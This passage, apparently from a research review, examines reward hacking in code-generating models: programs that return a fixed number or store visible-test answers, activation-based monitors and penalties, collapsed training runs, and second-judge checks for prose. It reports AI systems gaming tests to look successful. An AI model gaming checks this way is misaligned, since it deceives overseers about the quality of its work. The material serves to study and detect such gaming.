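$$\frac{s(1-m)}{s(1-m)+(1-s)f}$$

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, the share of passing programs that took shortcuts, $s$, was 40%, largely because the prompt invited shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, 28% of 4,000 programs passed the visible tests. Only 37 of the 4,000 took shortcuts, and about half of those passed, so $s$ was about 1.6%. If the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 20 would be correct.

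In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the code of programs that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones, to distinguish gaming from bugs. One program used a sound general method but missed an edge case, which they call a bug. Another returned the same number for any input because that number passed both visible tests. The model's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

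### Large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests as its measure of gaming. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features but require nothing beyond the task description. Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely.

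The team read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. Such a program is unfinished, and its visible score overstates its quality, but building the features one by one also did some good.

One of the exploits shows how selection can favour gaming. While searching for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, an agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded it for a program that had stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but 0% of the held-out ones.

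Another C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Claude had developed it against a separate, widely used suite of C programs, which also supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests. Most of the gap came from held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, something the visible tests didn't cover. The two sets measured different things, and a similar mismatch triggered the Icelandic parser alarm before training began.

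### Training runs that collapsed

Jiang and colleagues also trained models, and one of their smaller experiments shows how a gap can mislead when performance is poor. They rebuilt an earlier set-up in which the prompt includes one test and hides the others. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model receives a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small deduction for long code. They did ten training runs of 120 steps, each with a different random seed, then repeated them with an added penalty.

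The penalty came from a classifier that read the model's internal activity. After the model wrote a program, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and the classifier estimated the probability that the program cheated. The penalty was ten times that probability, so a program that passed the visible test by cheating could receive much less reward than an honest program that failed it.

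The researchers called a run collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of 60 evaluation problems, hacking if the gap between its visible and full pass rates was above 0.3, and honest otherwise.

| Penalty | Label | Runs | Visible pass rate | Full pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Hacking | 7 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.02 |
| No | Collapsed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Honest | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Yes | Hacking | 2 | 0.68 and 0.92 | 0.35 and 0.07 |
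| Yes | Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Honest | 7 | 0.42–0.55 | 0.23–0.45 |

The two collapsed runs without the penalty had a gap of exactly zero, the best possible result if the gap is the only measure. But a collapsed run hasn't gamed its metric, because the visible pass rate has fallen to nothing as well. A program that passes all the tests must also pass the visible one, so for a visible pass rate $v$ and a full pass rate $f$,

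$$\text{gap}=v-f\le v$$

A run with a visible pass rate below 0.3 can therefore never exceed the limit. For example, the "honest" run without the penalty passed the visible test on five of the 60 problems and solved none of them.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) avoids this by dividing the number of wrongly accepted answers by the number accepted, and leaves the result undefined when the scorer accepts nothing. In the "honest" run, all five accepted programs were wrong, so the share is 100%, but five programs give little evidence of whether the cause was cheating or mistakes. The paper's definition of hacking, like that of divergence, also requires the optimised score to rise, so a collapsed run does not count.

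### What the penalty changed

With the penalty, the average full pass rate rose from about 0.01 to 0.29, and nine of the ten penalised runs solved more problems than any run without it. This is stronger evidence than the drop in runs labelled as hacking, from seven to two, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test).

Runs with the same label also differed between seeds. One penalised run was labelled hacking because its gap was 0.333, only two problems above the limit, but it solved 35% of the problems, about as many as the runs labelled honest. The other penalised run labelled hacking had a gap of 0.85 and solved 7%. A team that trained only one model without the penalty would have had a 70% chance of seeing hacking and a 20% chance of seeing a collapse.

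In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their own monitor, which reads the model's internal activity as it writes, without an added question. The monitor's score was multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the reward. On a mix of sound and faulty tests, 81.6% of passing programs cheated when there was no penalty, compared with 2.7% at a weight of 10 and 81.3% at a weight of 0.5. The monitor gave cheating programs an average score of 0.88, so at a weight of 0.5 they still earned an average of $1-0.5\times0.88$, or 0.56, while failing programs earned slightly less than zero.

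A strong penalty can also make a generator stop producing programs. The team used an early version of the truthfulness classifier in ten runs and continued them to step 360. At that point, none of the passing programs was cheating, but six runs no longer produced a program for any problem, probably because the classifier also gave honest programs moderately high scores. During steps 61 to 120, programs that passed honestly earned a reward of 1 but received an average penalty of 1.99.

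With the team's own monitor, the average penalty on honest programs was only 0.05, and 22% of attempts still passed honestly at step 360. But in one run the generator had almost stopped writing programs, and in another it wrote none at step 120 but recovered by step 240. A version of the truthfulness classifier trained on more complete labels didn't cause the same decline, so asking about honesty was not itself the cause.

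### Which lessons apply to prose

Collapse can mislead a check on prose in the same way. An empty summary repeats no phrases and makes no false claims, so a low repetition rate or error count means little unless the summaries are also useful. A check on prose also needs a baseline for how much the measures disagree without gaming, taken from the base model's outputs before training.

The gap between visible and held-out pass rates is harder to apply to prose. Both rates count solved problems, so subtracting one from the other makes sense, but subtracting a readability rating from a ROUGE score does not. Prose also has no equivalent of the single failed test that can prove a program wrong.

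For prose, researchers often use a second judge instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another family. It acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. It checks whether the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, because a fixed bias in either judge can't cause that. This argument fails if the bias depends on something that training changes. For example, a judge that favours long answers will overrate answers more as they get longer.

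Holding back some marking criteria is closer to holding back tests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to give medical advice and found that coverage, which the reward measured, rose by five points, while appropriateness, which the reward left out, fell by 28. But two outside judges disagreed about whether training had helped on scientific questions, and both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing.

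The criteria judges use can reverse which model they prefer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges following the training criteria preferred the trained medical model to the base model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same class without those criteria preferred the base model on 78.4%. A program's held-out tests can settle such a conflict if they match the task description. For medical advice, a relevant expert has to read the answers and decide what the criteria left out.
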